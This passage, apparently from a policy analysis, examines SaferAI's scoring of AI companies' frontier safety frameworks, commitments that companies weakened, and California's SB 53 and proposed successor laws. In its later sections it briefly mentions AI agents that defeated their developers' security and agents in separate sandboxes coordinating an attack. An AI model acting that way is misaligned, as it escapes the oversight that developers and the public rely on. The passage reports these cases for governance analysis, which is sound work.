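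| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks scored especially low on finding unknown risks, with nine companies at 0% and the other three at no more than 10%. Most frameworks track two to four fixed areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describe no process for finding new ones. OpenAI once had such a process. An early version of its Preparedness Framework promised a team to look for new categories of risk, since the framework's list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

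Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, by describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. No framework set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so none had the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend.

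SB 53 may already have changed one of these figures. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for the law, uses its numbers to define severe harm. This threshold is far lower than thousands of deaths, but the framework still doesn't attach a probability to it.

Companies described security for model weights in more detail than any other safeguard. Amazon scored 74% for it, while no company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Nobody has an established way to show that a highly capable model will stay under control, whereas security teams can copy existing practice.

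In governance, the typical framework falls far short of the best available practices. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

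SaferAI suggests that companies could close much of the governance gap by adopting methods that banks and airlines already use, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. This is plausible, because a developer can appoint a risk officer more easily than it can learn to convert a test score into the probability of a disaster.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The study scores only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A company could also score well with a threshold that is much too high, because the criteria check whether a commitment exists, not whether it would work.

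Scoring involves judgement too, for instance in deciding whether a framework addresses something "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would raise the total by about 0.4 percentage points:

25 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.38

Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. A one-point gap is not meaningful, but Cohere would need dozens of generous scoring decisions to rank first.

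SaferAI developed the standard it scores against. The criteria come from the framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also worked on the study. A developer that considers numerical estimates of catastrophe misleading will therefore lose points, even if its reasoning is careful. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third. SaferAI discloses this in a footnote, and readers can check the published reasoning, but an outside scorer would have been better.

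Other organisations rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also places Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Both count evidence beyond the frameworks, such as published safety research. A customer choosing a supplier should look at these rankings too, since a company's research and model reports show more about how it behaves than its promises do.

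The scores don't show how far AI companies are behind airlines or nuclear plants. The criteria draw on practices in those industries, but the researchers didn't score an airline's public documents against them, and an airline might not get 100% either. The 54% for a hypothetical company is also a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select the scorers' most generous judgements. In addition, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, which may find it easy to promise precautions they don't yet need.

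Several scores are now out of date. The study assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, but Anthropic has since rewritten it and dropped its promise to pause. Google has also moved from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic would probably lose points today for dropping that promise and gain some for its trustees' new right to request an outside review.

### Commitments that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both lost points.

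| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named three councils that might review its decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example for one threshold | Refers to "substantially accelerating" progress, with no number |
| Google DeepMind | Would update its safety case after red-teaming | May update it if monitoring makes this necessary |
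| xAI | Committed to outside red-teaming of its safeguards | May give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly explained why it made its framework vaguer, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were fixing a mistake or becoming less careful. Google DeepMind may have found that its old threshold measured the wrong thing. xAI's draft had included numerical limits on capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, had no such limits.

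Anthropic made a bigger change than any of these when it removed its promise to pause, but it published a long argument for the change, which critics could answer. SB 53 now requires every large developer that materially changes its framework to explain why, though the explanation doesn't have to be a good one.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

If a developer promises in its framework that jailbreaks will succeed less than 1% of the time, and they succeed 3% of the time, it has broken its framework and may owe California up to $1 million. A developer with the same 3% rate that promised only "appropriate measures" against jailbreaks has probably broken nothing, although its customers are no safer.

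Other parts of SB 53 have a similar effect. A company's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under its framework, so a company that commits to fewer assessments has less to report. A company must also justify any material change to its framework, but it does not have to justify starting with a vague one.

Companies can also write one document for regulators and keep more ambitious promises in another. OpenAI (2026) described the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May as applying "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal obligations. Its older Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which SaferAI found less comprehensive than Anthropic's scaling policy. A court might treat both documents as part of a company's framework, but it is unclear what would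 count as a violation.

The problem may be limited. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, which is hardly enough to make lawyers delete every number, but also hardly enough to make the company keep an expensive promise.

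Precise promises are also useful to people outside the company. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the accusation is right, the group could make it only because OpenAI had promised something specific.

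The EU's approach gives companies less to gain from being vague, because the Code sets out what a framework must contain and an empty one can itself be a failure to comply. But the fines are much larger, which gives cautious lawyers more reason to keep each promise modest.

It is too early to measure the effect of either law. xAI weakened its framework before Newsom signed SB 53, which shows that companies can make their frameworks vaguer without a law prompting them to.

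The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report about putting SB 53 into practice, lists choices California still faces, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be. California could require numbers but let companies choose them. Each framework would have to state a risk tolerance, a measurable target for each main safeguard and the name of the body that can stop a release. Some companies would pick lenient figures, but customers and journalists could compare them, which nobody can do with a phrase like "appropriate measures".

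### Flexible standards or binding rules

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports this argument. If a 2024 law had required developers to test chatbots for harmful answers, it would not have prepared anyone for agents in separate sandboxes coordinating an attack. The required test might also have taken time that companies could have used to look for newer dangers.

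*Trust but Verify* describes the same difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what supports it, while public bodies check their claims. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but their employers have a stake in how governments handle the dilemma.

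So far, compliance with SB 53 has been trusted more than verified. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a 2025 memo from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register that starts in 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires developers to have an audit.

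California may soon go further. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

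Legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December. AB 1 would add embedded evaluators, strengthen enforcement and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that developers spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary version of this delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills and says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what the law should have been.

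Some companies also want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models that define the frontier before they are released. It also asks governments to set safety standards and gradually tighten limits on AI that does AI research by itself. Microsoft's own framework scored 18%, so the company is asking for more than it had promised to do. How governments define the frontier will matter a great deal, because a company can easily support tests that fall mostly on its competitors.

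A test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was still testing. California's proposal covers this better because it applies from training onward. Governments would also need enough skilled testers and secure places for them to work. AISI is among the most experienced public testers, yet after its July incident it had to pause its riskiest cyber tests until October. If the law had required those tests before every release, AISI would have had to delay new models or let them be released without the tests.

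*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined four regulatory systems and found that all rely mainly on companies' own governance. This assumes that a company understands and can control the risks of its activities. An autonomous agent weakens both assumptions, particularly for a bank or hospital that didn't build it. The paper concludes that supervision after something has gone wrong becomes ineffective, and that regulation should also reach developers and others in the supply chain. Microsoft funded the research, though the paper's conclusion would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

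The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a law can fix some requirements and leave others open. It can set who must submit to testing, what access testers get, how soon a company must report an incident and who can order a shutdown, since these rules don't need to change with every new model. The tests do need to change, so a public body should be able to revise them without new legislation. SB 53 already sets deadlines for reporting incidents. It could also set the terms of independent testing, and it could count a break-in at another company as an incident even if nobody gets hurt.

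The federal government could still undo much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Moses notes that a US Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws.
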